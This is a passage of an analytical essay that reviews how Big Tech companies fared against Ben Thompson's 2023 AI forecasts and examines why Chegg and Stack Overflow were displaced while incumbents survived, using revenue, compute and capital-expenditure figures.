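The less optimistic view of Microsoft is that it depends too much on one customer, OpenAI. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still owed $6.0 billion at the end of that year. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. If the two figures cover the same revenue, Microsoft's AI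 revenue totaled about $34.4 billion (24.1 ÷ 0.7), of which only about $10 billion came from other customers.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has criticised this kind of dependence. In October he told investors that a few quarters of growth from "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" did not amount to a business. He wanted many smaller customers instead. Microsoft was nevertheless adding another very large customer. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

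Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells with its office software, was supposed to bring in the smaller customers. It went on sale to large companies in November 2023 at $30 a month per person, but sold slowly. Microsoft reported 30 million paid users in July 2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. The company had more than 450 million business subscriptions to its office software, so about one in fifteen included Copilot. At full price, 30 million users would bring in $10.8 billion a year, less than half of what OpenAI paid, and large customers usually negotiate discounts.

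In October Microsoft gave no new count of paying users. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Nadella instead said daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Without the underlying numbers, investors can't tell how large Copilot has become. But Microsoft has begun to address the danger Thompson saw in charging per employee. From 1 December 2026 it also bills smaller businesses by default for heavy use of Copilot, so an agent that does a person's work can bring in revenue even if that person's subscription ends.

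Microsoft was also building its own models. Its contract with OpenAI had held it back from competing until new terms in 2025 removed that restriction. By July 2026 it was using its own MAI models in some features where they were cheaper or where customers wanted their data kept in a particular country. Stan (2026) notes in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's work. Customers may not notice when Microsoft switches models, because 90% of Copilot queries go through an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task.

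In October Microsoft announced a larger model, MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion for each piece of text it processes, which keeps running costs down. Mustafa Suleyman, who came to Microsoft from Inflection, told employees that it outperformed the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the computing power to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) relays this claim from Business Insider. The claim rests on confidential comparisons that outsiders cannot repeat. It also concerns base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into useful assistants, and a lead at that stage may not last.

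In November Microsoft released seven more models, including MAI Code 2 for GitHub Copilot and one for cybersecurity, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertised their value for money. That suits Microsoft, which mostly needs cheaper replacements for models it already rents and can save a good deal without ever having the best model.

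Thompson was right that Microsoft would do well. But he gave its exclusive position with OpenAI as a main reason, and Azure grew faster after Microsoft lost that position than it was growing when he wrote.

### Apple

Thompson began his forecast for Apple with Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that engineers had shrunk to run on an iPhone within weeks of its release. Apple then adapted the model and its own operating system to work well together. Thompson expected later Apple chips to suit such models even better. App makers could then offer image generation without renting servers, and people would have another reason to buy Apple's devices. This would hurt companies that ran image generators in data centres and the cloud companies that served them.

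He borrowed the logic from the programmer Joel Spolsky, who had written that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". A complement is something people use with a product, such as petrol with a car. When petrol gets cheaper, cars become more attractive. Similarly, if AI models were free, Apple could sell more phones.

The most useful models instead grew far too large to run on a phone, and the cloud companies that Thompson had expected to lose business were among the main winners. Apple built a small model, with about 3 billion parameters, to run on its devices and a larger one for its servers, but both were weak. In June 2024 it promised that Siri, its voice assistant, would soon understand a user's messages and appointments, but in March 2025 it postponed the improvement.

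In his 2025 review on Stratechery, Thompson called Apple's AI effort a "debacle" but still thought its main business was safe. People used ChatGPT and Claude as apps on their iPhones, so better chatbots did not make the phone less useful. He was more worried about what might come after the phone. The internet had helped Microsoft for years because people reached it on Windows computers, but it also prepared the way for smartphones, which Microsoft missed. Thompson advised Apple to work more closely with OpenAI and build new kinds of AI devices. If Apple insisted on its own models, he thought it should buy a company such as Mistral and spend billions more.

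In July 2025 Walter Piecyk and Joe Galone, analysts at the research firm LightShed Partners, argued that Apple should replace its chief executive, Tim Cook, because failing at AI could leave the company unable to grow.

In the last three months of 2025, Apple's revenue rose 16% from a year earlier to $143.8 billion. iPhone sales rose 23% to $85.3 billion, although Apple had still not released its improved Siri. By November 2026, Apple was worth more than any other company.

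Apple took Thompson's advice to find a partner, but it chose Google. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple would base its next generation of models, including those behind the new Siri, on Google's Gemini. The models would run on Apple's devices and on servers Apple controls, so Google would not receive users' data. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year, a twentieth of what Google was paying Apple to be Safari's default search engine.

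The arrangement also saved Apple from having to match its rivals' spending. Its capital expenditure in the year to September 2025 was about $13 billion, a small fraction of what the other four were spending. But Apple now depends for an important feature on Google, whose Android is the main rival to the iPhone's operating system. Google could raise its price or release its newest features on Android phones first. Apple would then have to find another supplier or develop the technology itself, which it will have had less practice doing.

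Thompson wrote about Apple again in November 2026, after American voters had backed limits on new data centres in nearly every local ballot on the subject. He argued in *2026.46* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026) that models that run on phones will matter more if computing power stays scarce. Fewer data centres would also ease a shortage of memory chips, and he thought no company would benefit from that more than Apple. This revives his 2023 argument for a different reason, and it is too early to judge whether he is right.

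### Amazon

When Thompson wrote in 2023, Amazon had no popular chatbot, and he saw few obvious uses for generated text and pictures in its online store. He focused on AWS, its cloud business, which provided computing for training AI models. Generating each picture or answer also requires computing, and he expected this everyday use to become the larger part of AWS's AI business.

He was unsure how many chips AWS should buy. If it bought too few, it would have to turn customers away, and any excess would sit idle. Models that ran on Apple's devices might also reduce demand. Training Stable Diffusion had taken only 150,000 hours of chip time and cost about $600,000, so it was reasonable to wonder how much computing power AI would need. Two years later DeepSeek used nearly nineteen times as many hours to train V3, and investors thought its cost was astonishingly low.

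By June 2025 Thompson was "much more optimistic" about Amazon, though he thought its own AI models were poor. AWS mostly charges for what customers use, so it could gain from AI agents that did office work, even if they ruined software companies that charged per employee. He also expected Amazon's partnership with Anthropic to be steadier than Microsoft's with OpenAI. ChatGPT's popularity had made OpenAI a rival to Microsoft, while Anthropic sold mainly to businesses and could comfortably build on AWS.

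On Amazon's results call in July 2025, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked about a common view among investors that AWS was falling behind in AI and losing customers to its rivals. Growth rates were good evidence for that view. AWS had grown by 17.5% in the previous quarter, compared with 32% for Google's cloud and 39% for Azure. AWS was much larger than Google's cloud, so it could add more dollars of revenue while growing more slowly, but it seemed late to AI despite its early start in the cloud.

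AWS's growth picked up within months, and in the last quarter of 2025 its revenue rose 24% to $35.6 billion, its fastest growth in more than three years. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company most closely tied to Microsoft, also became a large customer, so Amazon was supplying both of the leading entrants. OpenAI gave AWS the rights to distribute Frontier and planned to buy 2 gigawatts of computing on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

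On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office tasks (Amazon, 2026). Ergo is the strongest evidence that Amazon can build good models itself, and it is a convenient test of how much that ability matters.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |
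| DeepSWE (public, programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |

Amazon compared its model Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on twelve tests. Ergo won all three of Amazon's private tests but only one of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that the private tests are more objective because no developer can have trained on them, and open models do tend to score lower on private tests. But Amazon's private tests use tasks from its own businesses, which may favor Ergo. The results fit both explanations, and an outside group could settle the matter with its own private tests.

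All three models score about the same on DeepSWE, but Fable 5.2 scores more than three times as high as Ergo on very long tasks. Amazon says that on its private software tasks, Ergo takes 14.3 minutes and costs $1.41 on average, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Customers can download Ergo and run it themselves, but many will rent it through AWS. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that a faster version, which runs on Amazon's newest chips, produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard service. Spolsky's logic applies here too, because a free model makes the chips it runs on more useful. If customers prefer Claude or an OpenAI model, AWS can sell them that instead.

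### Meta

Thompson's 2023 case for Meta was mainly about advertising and video recommendations rather than chatbots. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, and Meta could no longer reliably tell which advertisements had led to a purchase. Thompson expected AI to fill the gap by estimating who would respond to an advertisement and which sales had resulted from it. AI could also choose videos from everyone on Facebook and Instagram, whereas earlier systems had chosen mainly from a person's friends. Only Google could afford to match Meta's investment, so he thought Apple's rule would eventually strengthen Meta against smaller rivals.

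In *AI and the Big Five*, a comment on Thompson's article of the same title, Treacy (2023) noted that Meta's shares were recovering but that investors still seemed to doubt that the worst was over. The shares nearly tripled that year, and Meta's revenue, almost all of it from advertising, rose from $117 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2025.

Thompson was wrong about the cost. He expected Meta's spending to peak while it built its first AI data centres and fall significantly once it only had to maintain and upgrade them. Meta's capital expenditure was about $32 billion in 2022. In October 2026 it said that the year's figure might reach $145 billion, more than four times as much, and its shares fell. Herrera reports that its cash had also turned negative, probably meaning free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure.

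Much of the extra spending went on building leading models, an ambition that Thompson's first article barely discussed. From 2023 Meta gave away its Llama models, and developers praised it for doing so. Meta sold advertisements rather than access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and outsiders' improvements could make its own products cheaper to run. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed model the way Meta depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone.

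Llama 4 damaged that reputation in April 2025. Critics accused Meta of gaming a public ranking, and Meta delayed the model's largest version. Zuckerberg then personally contacted hundreds of researchers and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars to join a new laboratory of about 50 people. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the laboratory.

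Thompson took this spree as evidence that he had underestimated the danger to Meta. People have limited time, so using ChatGPT leaves them less for Instagram. He also set out the opposite case, which is that Meta has no cloud business to recover the cost of its models and profits from other companies' AI without paying for it. When ChatGPT users made pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, they posted many of them on Instagram. Meta would lose little by waiting if AI turned out to be an ordinary tool. But if AI turned out to be far more powerful, whoever had it might not share it, and Meta could be replaced, as Facebook replaced the social network MySpace.

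Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept its weights private, unlike those of the Llama models. It has since released an open version, Muse Spark Open, which did poorly on two of the tests Amazon reported. It scored 28.1 on Amazon's private software tasks, less than half of Ergo's score, and 5.1 on the command-line test, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3. It did much better on a test of professional work, scoring 86.3 to Kimi's 89.0. The open version may be much less capable than Meta's best model, so these scores are a weak guide to its closed models. However, the closed models had not reached the top of the public rankings by December 2026 either.

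People who dismissed Meta after Llama 4 have therefore been right about its models so far but wrong about its business. Thompson returned to a favorable view of the company. In a later commentary, after OpenAI began testing advertisements, he described Meta as the best of the five at carrying out its plans, according to Longport, an investors' news service.

### Nvidia, TSMC and the cost of each answer

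Thompson's best forecast in January 2023 was that the biggest winners might be two companies outside the five, Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. Developers had written their programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, which made it hard to switch to other chips. He expected Nvidia to face competition from chips that the big companies designed for themselves, such as Google's, but thought that TSMC would make everyone's chips.

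Nvidia was worth about $360 billion at the start of 2023, and it had become the most valuable company in the world by the time Apple passed it in October 2026. Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft use TSMC for their own AI chips, and Thompson and Sharp report that Intel was still struggling to become an alternative. This forecast deserves more credit than most, because the reasoning was right as well as the outcome. Thompson's view of Nvidia is now mixed. He thinks limits on data centres would reduce its sales but make its efficient chips more valuable, and that the cloud companies, its biggest customers, are also its biggest long-term threat.

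Thompson was also right that people underrated the cost of running AI. An ordinary web service costs almost nothing for each extra use, but every AI answer takes computing power. This cost led Microsoft to charge heavy Copilot users by consumption.

### Favourites and laggards

Forecasters misjudged the companies they favoured as well as those they dismissed. Microsoft was the favourite, but it lost its exclusive hold on OpenAI, and Copilot sold slowly. Apple seemed to have failed at AI, but its iPhone sales still grew by 23%. Amazon seemed late to AI but became a supplier to both leading entrants.

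Share prices since January 2023 show a similar pattern. By Bloomberg's figures for November 2026, Microsoft's market value had grown from about $1.7 trillion to $3.7 trillion, a multiple of 2.2. The multiple was 2.5 for Apple, which started at about $2.1 trillion, and 3.1 for Amazon, which started at about $0.9 trillion. An investor who bought only Microsoft, the favourite, would have done worse than one who bought only Apple or Amazon. These figures partly reflect starting prices, since Amazon's shares had halved in 2022, so they are weak evidence about AI itself. They do show that an investor can pick a company that does well and still earn less than on another, because its price may already include the good news.

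None of the four companies had one of the best general-purpose models in December 2026, but all of their main businesses were larger than when ChatGPT appeared. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft could sell or use other companies' models, and Meta used AI to improve its advertising. This worked because several developers were competing to supply them. If only one company had a leading model and refused to share it, companies without one would be in much more danger, as Thompson warned about Meta.

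| Company | Thompson in January 2023 | Thompson in June 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Best placed, through OpenAI, Bing and office software | Still strong, but the tie with OpenAI was fraying | Azure grew 48%; exclusivity ended; Copilot sold slowly at first |
| Apple | Would gain from free models running on its devices | AI effort a debacle, main business safe | Most valuable company; rents Gemini from Google |
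| Amazon | Would gain from renting out chips, if it judged demand well | Much more optimistic, though its models were poor | Supplies Anthropic and OpenAI; Ergo trails the best closed models |
| Meta | AI would repair and strengthen its advertising | Greater danger than he had realised | Advertising grew strongly; spending soared; models still behind |

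## Established companies that AI did displace

All five incumbents still had their main businesses in December 2026, so comparing them with one another can't explain why they survived. They all have size, cash and famous brands, any of which might have protected them or made no difference. Testing these explanations requires companies that had a sound business before ChatGPT and lost it to AI. Chegg, which sells homework help, is the clearest case. Stack Overflow, where programmers ask one another questions, has lost nearly all its new questions. Business-software companies lost a great deal of market value in early 2026, but that does not mean they lost customers.

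### Chegg's warning

Chegg's subscribers could look up worked solutions to their homework or ask its experts new questions. Subscriptions started at $15.95 a month, according to BNN Bloomberg. In February 2023 Chegg (2023) forecast revenue of $745–760 million for the year. Its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, expected advances in AI to benefit the company, which already used an early OpenAI model in its writing tools.

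Three months later Rosensweig was much less confident. Sign-ups had met expectations early in the year, but since March students had become much more interested in ChatGPT, and fewer were joining. Existing subscribers were still staying at high rates. Chegg (2023) stopped forecasting beyond the next quarter, and Fortune (2023) reported that Chegg's shares fell by more than 49% the following day.

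If displacement would have halved Chegg's value, a 49% fall would imply that the probability of displacement had risen by 98 percentage points, which is barely possible. Investors must have thought that displacement would destroy nearly all of that value, or that profits would shrink even if Chegg kept most of its customers.

| Year | Revenue, $ million | Change on previous year | Subscribers during the year, millions |
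|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 766.9 | −1% | 8.2 |
| 2023 | 716.3 | −7% | 7.7 |
| 2024 | 617.6 | −14% | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 376.9 | −39% | – |
| 2026 | about 200 | about −47% | – |

The 2026 figure is revenue for the first three quarters plus Chegg's forecast for the fourth. Chegg (2026) reported in February that its main product still served more than a million students, a narrower measure than the yearly totals in the table.

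The investors who sold Chegg shares in May 2023 were right, though the company's revenue fell by only 7% that year. A subscription business shrinks slowly at first when fewer people sign up. Suppose a company has 1 million subscribers, loses 40% of them each year as they graduate or cancel, and replaces them with 400,000 new ones. If sign-ups halve, it has 800,000 subscribers after one year, 680,000 after two and 608,000 after three, and eventually settles at 500,000. Chegg did much worse than this hypothetical company, so its sign-ups probably kept falling.

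Chegg had problems before ChatGPT, but they don't explain why it lost three quarters of its revenue in four years. College enrolment had dropped during the pandemic, and although Chegg's main services grew by 10% in 2022, six of those ten percentage points came from buying Busuu, a language-learning app. But subscriptions were growing again in late 2022.

### What Chegg tried

Chegg announced a tutor built with OpenAI in the spring of 2023 and then developed its own language models. Chegg (2024) reported that these models had cut the cost of answering a new question by more than 75% and had produced 2.2 million solutions in January 2024. A year later, the company was combining its own material with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Students asked 66% more questions in 2024 than in 2023, but there were fewer paying students, as language models had also made answers available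 elsewhere for free.

Rosensweig had counted on Chegg's private data, which included billions of pieces of learning content and the work of 150,000 experts. But a student with a calculus problem doesn't need Chegg's particular solution, because a model that has learned calculus from other sources can write another one.

In February 2025 Chegg sued Google, blaming AI Overviews for its loss of traffic. Chegg (2025) reported that visits from non-subscribers were down 49% in January, compared with a decline of 8% in the second quarter of 2024. It accused Google of requiring websites to supply content for the summaries in order to appear in search, of abusing its monopoly, and of profiting from Chegg's work without paying. Chegg had long published students' questions where search engines could find them, because that brought in customers. It argued that Google was now using such material to keep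 those customers on its own page.

Chegg had an obvious interest in blaming Google, which it was suing. Its subscriber numbers were already down 9% from a year earlier in the last quarter of 2023, months before AI Overviews launched. The decline became much steeper after the launch, but chatbots were also improving, so the timing can't show how much each contributed. If Chegg was even partly right, Google, an incumbent, worsened a decline that a new entrant had started.

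Money did not save Chegg either. It had $1.3 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2022, but it also had about $1.2 billion of debt, so little of that was free to spend. In 2023 it paid off about half the debt at a discount and committed $300 million to buying back its own shares. That $300 million is about four times the company's market value in November 2026, which StockStory's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026) put at $74 million, with shares at 68 cents. The money could have paid for a longer attempt to adapt, although it is hard to think of a homework product that would have kept students paying.

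Chegg's other main business is training for work, which brought in only 11% of its revenue in 2023. In early 2026 Chegg expected this business to grow at least 10% that year, but in the third quarter the business's revenue fell 6%, to $16.4 million, and revenue from homework help halved to $30 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). By then Chegg had paid off its convertible debt and had $43.6 million left. Rosensweig now describes Chegg as an "employability company" that helps people find internships and jobs.

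### Stack Overflow's questions

Stack Overflow lost its users faster than Chegg did, but it had been declining for longer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly question counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
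|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper. In August, PPC Land (2026) reported 207,204 questions for March 2014, 35 more than the same database showed in October.

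The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow fell by an average of about 0.6% a month between its peak and November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It has since fallen by almost 10% a month. At the earlier rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. This calculation attributes every change since 2022 to AI, including any caused by the site's strict moderation or by experts leaving as the number of questions fell.

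Researchers estimated ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the change in posting after its release with the change on similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, a method called difference in differences. The comparison sites were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where its answers were poor. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16%. The reduction grew over time and was larger for the most popular programming languages, for which the models had the most training data. New posts received about as many votes as before, so the decline was not limited to bad questions.

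The method assumes that posting on all the sites would have changed at the same rate without ChatGPT. If some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions, the true effect was larger than 16%. The estimate also covers only the first months, when ChatGPT was far worse at programming than the models of 2026. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 in Stack Overflow's surveys, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

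As at Chegg, newcomers left first. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In the communities whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while the number of committed regulars barely changed. These communities need newcomers because some of them later answer other people's questions.

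The company behind Stack Overflow has so far survived the collapse of its public forum. It sells businesses a private version of its software, licenses its archive to AI developers and carries advertising. One of its executives argued in October 2026 that people were now getting the same knowledge in other ways, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That is a fair defence of the old answers, but an archive that gains fewer than 1,000 questions a month will have little about new programming tools, and AI developers may pay less for it as it ages.

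### The fall in software shares

Investors in business-software companies also panicked in 2026. At the end of January, Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent handle legal, sales and financial work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and software, fell by about 16%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell by almost 20%. Investors feared that companies would replace specialised software with agents, or would need fewer subscriptions because they had fewer employees.

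The add-ons were only days old, so hardly any customers could have replaced their software with them. The fall should count as a forecast.

A company's share price can fall sharply without a visible loss of business. In late January, ServiceNow, whose software manages requests and routine work inside large organisations, reported that its subscription revenue had grown by 21% and that 98% of its business was renewing. Its shares fell by about 10% the next day.

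A company with a high renewal rate can still lose revenue to AI. Suppose a customer pays for 1,000 employees, then renews for 800 because agents do some of the work. The seller has kept the customer but lost a fifth of the revenue from it. Net revenue retention is a better measure because it divides what last year's customers pay now by what they paid then. In this example it would be 80%.

Long contracts also delay evidence of displacement. If a company's contracts last three years and expire at an even rate, only about 28% of them will have come up for renewal in the ten months after the February fall. Chegg's students, by contrast, could leave within weeks. Microsoft, the largest seller of business software, is still growing, but its cloud business drives much of that growth. Smaller software companies have no such business, so it is still unclear whether the February forecast will hold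 for them.

### Four questions about each company

The table compares the companies on four possible protections: their own compute, control over how they reached users, data that a model could not get elsewhere, and income that AI did not threaten.

| Company | Own compute | Own route to users | Data unavailable elsewhere | Other income | Main business by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg | No | No, relied heavily on search | Yes, but students could do without it | Little | Mostly lost |
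| Stack Overflow | No | No, relied heavily on search | No, its archive was public | Some | Public forum mostly lost |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Kept |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Apple | Some | Yes | Partly | Yes | Kept |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Kept |
| ServiceNow | Little | Yes, through customers' workplaces | Yes, customers' records | Little | Undecided |

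Among the seven companies other than ServiceNow, the five survivors had a route to users and the two displaced companies did not. No other factor separates the two groups as cleanly. Compute comes close, but Apple owned far less of it than the other survivors and still did well. Chegg was displaced despite its private data, and Meta survived with little income besides advertising.

Google and Chegg are the most useful companies to compare, because both answered questions that a chatbot could answer. Google owned the page where people typed their questions and could put its own AI there. Chegg could build an AI too, but students had to find it first, and many had found Chegg through Google. Chegg (2025) reported that it lost both subscribers and advertising revenue when those visits declined.

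What a company sells may matter more than any of the four protections. Revenue at Busuu, Chegg's language-learning business, grew by 9% in 2024, while Chegg's total subscription revenue fell by 14%. Neither Busuu nor Chegg's homework service had a leading AI model of its own, but learning a language takes months of practice, whereas a student who has a homework answer needs nothing more. Coursera was also still growing in mid-2026, according to StockStory's *Chegg Earnings* (2026). It sells online courses and certificates, and although a chatbot can explain a subject, it can't award a university's certificate.

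Seven companies are too few to separate these explanations. If five of them share a trait that made no difference, there is still a 1 in 21 chance that the two without it are the two that AI displaced, because there are 21 ways to choose two companies from seven. With four traits to try, the chance that at least one fits this well by luck could be as high as 19%. The survivors were also much larger. Alphabet's 2022 revenue was nearly 370 times Chegg's, and size alone might explain why it had the time and money to respond.

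The comparison also has the same bias as Christensen's 77 cases, since it includes Chegg and Stack Overflow only because they collapsed. A better test would list every company that sold answers, courses or reference material online in November 2022, record the protections each had then, and count how many kept their revenue.

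## How far compute, cash and research staff explain the outcome

Among the seven companies with a clear outcome, compute distinguished the survivors from the displaced companies almost as well as a route to users did, with Apple as the exception. The argument for compute is that AI needs huge numbers of chips, which the incumbents already owned or could buy faster than anyone else with cash from their older businesses. If that is right, start-ups should have struggled to get chips, and the companies with the most chips should have done best. The evidence differs depending on whether "best" means keeping a core business or building the strongest models.

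### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates ownership of AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It converts each type of chip by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations the chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. For example, a million of Google's seventh-generation chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Chips also differ in memory and software, so Epoch AI treats the conversions as approximate.

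Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta about a tenth. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so the five companies must have acquired most of the new compute.

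Google's lead comes from designing its own chips. According to Bergen and Purnell's *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* (2025), the company developed its first tensor processing units (TPUs) more than a decade ago to speed up search results and later adapted them for harder AI tasks. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's compute, while the other large owners rely mainly on Nvidia. Google still pays Broadcom for TPUs, but Nvidia's prices and waiting lists affect it much less.

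For years Google was almost the only user of its TPU chips. In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy some, and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments involve TPUs. Google now earns money by supplying the chips to its closest competitors.

Even Google ran short of computing power, and in July 2026 it warned that it would have to rent some from other companies at a higher cost than its own (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*).

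### Capital expenditure since 2022

| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 29 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |

The 2025 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and most of the earlier ones are calculated from its growth rates. Alphabet's 2022 figure is from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, and Amazon's 2022 and 2023 figures are from its annual reports. The 2026 plans are from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Amazon's totals include spending on warehouses and delivery vans.

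The four companies spent about $155 billion in both 2022 and 2023, so they did not rush to buy compute in the first full year after ChatGPT. Only Microsoft, which was supplying OpenAI, raised its spending substantially, while Meta and Amazon cut theirs. Google took more than a year after its "code red" to speed up construction. Any protection compute gave Google and Meta in 2023 came mostly from data centres they had already built for search, video and advertising. The rush began in 2024, and by 2026 the four planned to spend $720–740 billion.

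### How Alphabet paid for it

In 2025 Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash, mostly from advertising. After $91.5 billion of capital expenditure, it had about $73 billion of free cash flow. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors' money to grow, while Google could pay for data centres with revenue from search ads.

The data centres then began to earn money. Google's cloud revenue rose from $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $30.7 billion a year later, and cloud operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The $7.5 billion increase in cloud operating profit equals about four fifths of the growth in Alphabet's total operating profit.

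But Alphabet was spending more cash than it brought in. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, so its operations must have generated about $42.3 billion. Alphabet had also built up inventory for the TPU systems it sells and paid a European fine, which Rijo puts at $5.2 billion. Without the fine, free cash flow would still have been about minus $3.9 billion.

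Kataria dates the change to the second quarter, but also reports that free cash flow fell 74% from a year earlier, which would leave a positive figure positive. The third quarter is the first in which free cash flow was clearly negative.

Alphabet's operating profit still rose by 30%, partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, even though the cash is spent at once. Its net income fell by 24%, mainly because of losses on its shares in other companies. Alphabet put about 65% of its infrastructure spending that quarter into servers and networking, which last about six years, and the rest into data centres, which last from seven to 40. If the whole $51.4 billion went on infrastructure, and the data centres last 20 years on average, it will reduce profit by about $6.5 billion a year at first (33.4 ÷ 6 + 18 ÷ 20 ≈ 6.5), with most of the cost appearing in later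 years.

Other incumbents also had negative free cash flow. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Meta's was also negative in the third quarter, but Microsoft's was not.

Epoch AI had anticipated this. It found that cash from operations was growing by 23% a year at the five largest builders of data centres, while capital expenditure was growing by 70%. At those rates, a company that spends half of its operating cash on construction will spend all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI projected that, if the trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026 for the group and in early 2027 for Alphabet. Alphabet reached that point sooner than projected.

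### What negative cash flow does to the argument

Google paid for its data centres with search profits until 2025, but those profits no longer cover the full cost. In June 2026 it announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI construction, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and in August it sold $25 billion of bonds. Anthropic's share offering raised about $81 billion in November. Google, the largest owner of compute, and Anthropic, a five-year-old start-up, therefore sought similar amounts from outside investors that year.

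Alphabet still has an advantage in borrowing, because it makes about $40 billion of operating profit a quarter and could return to positive cash flow by building less. But that would be harder than it sounds, because by the end of September it had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. These include chips, electricity and video rights. Rijo reports that it had also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment.

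Customers had committed to cover much of this spending through contracts with Alphabet worth $567.7 billion, but Anthropic alone may account for a fifth of that sum. If demand for AI fell sharply, the compute that helped protect Google would become a financial burden.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic rented

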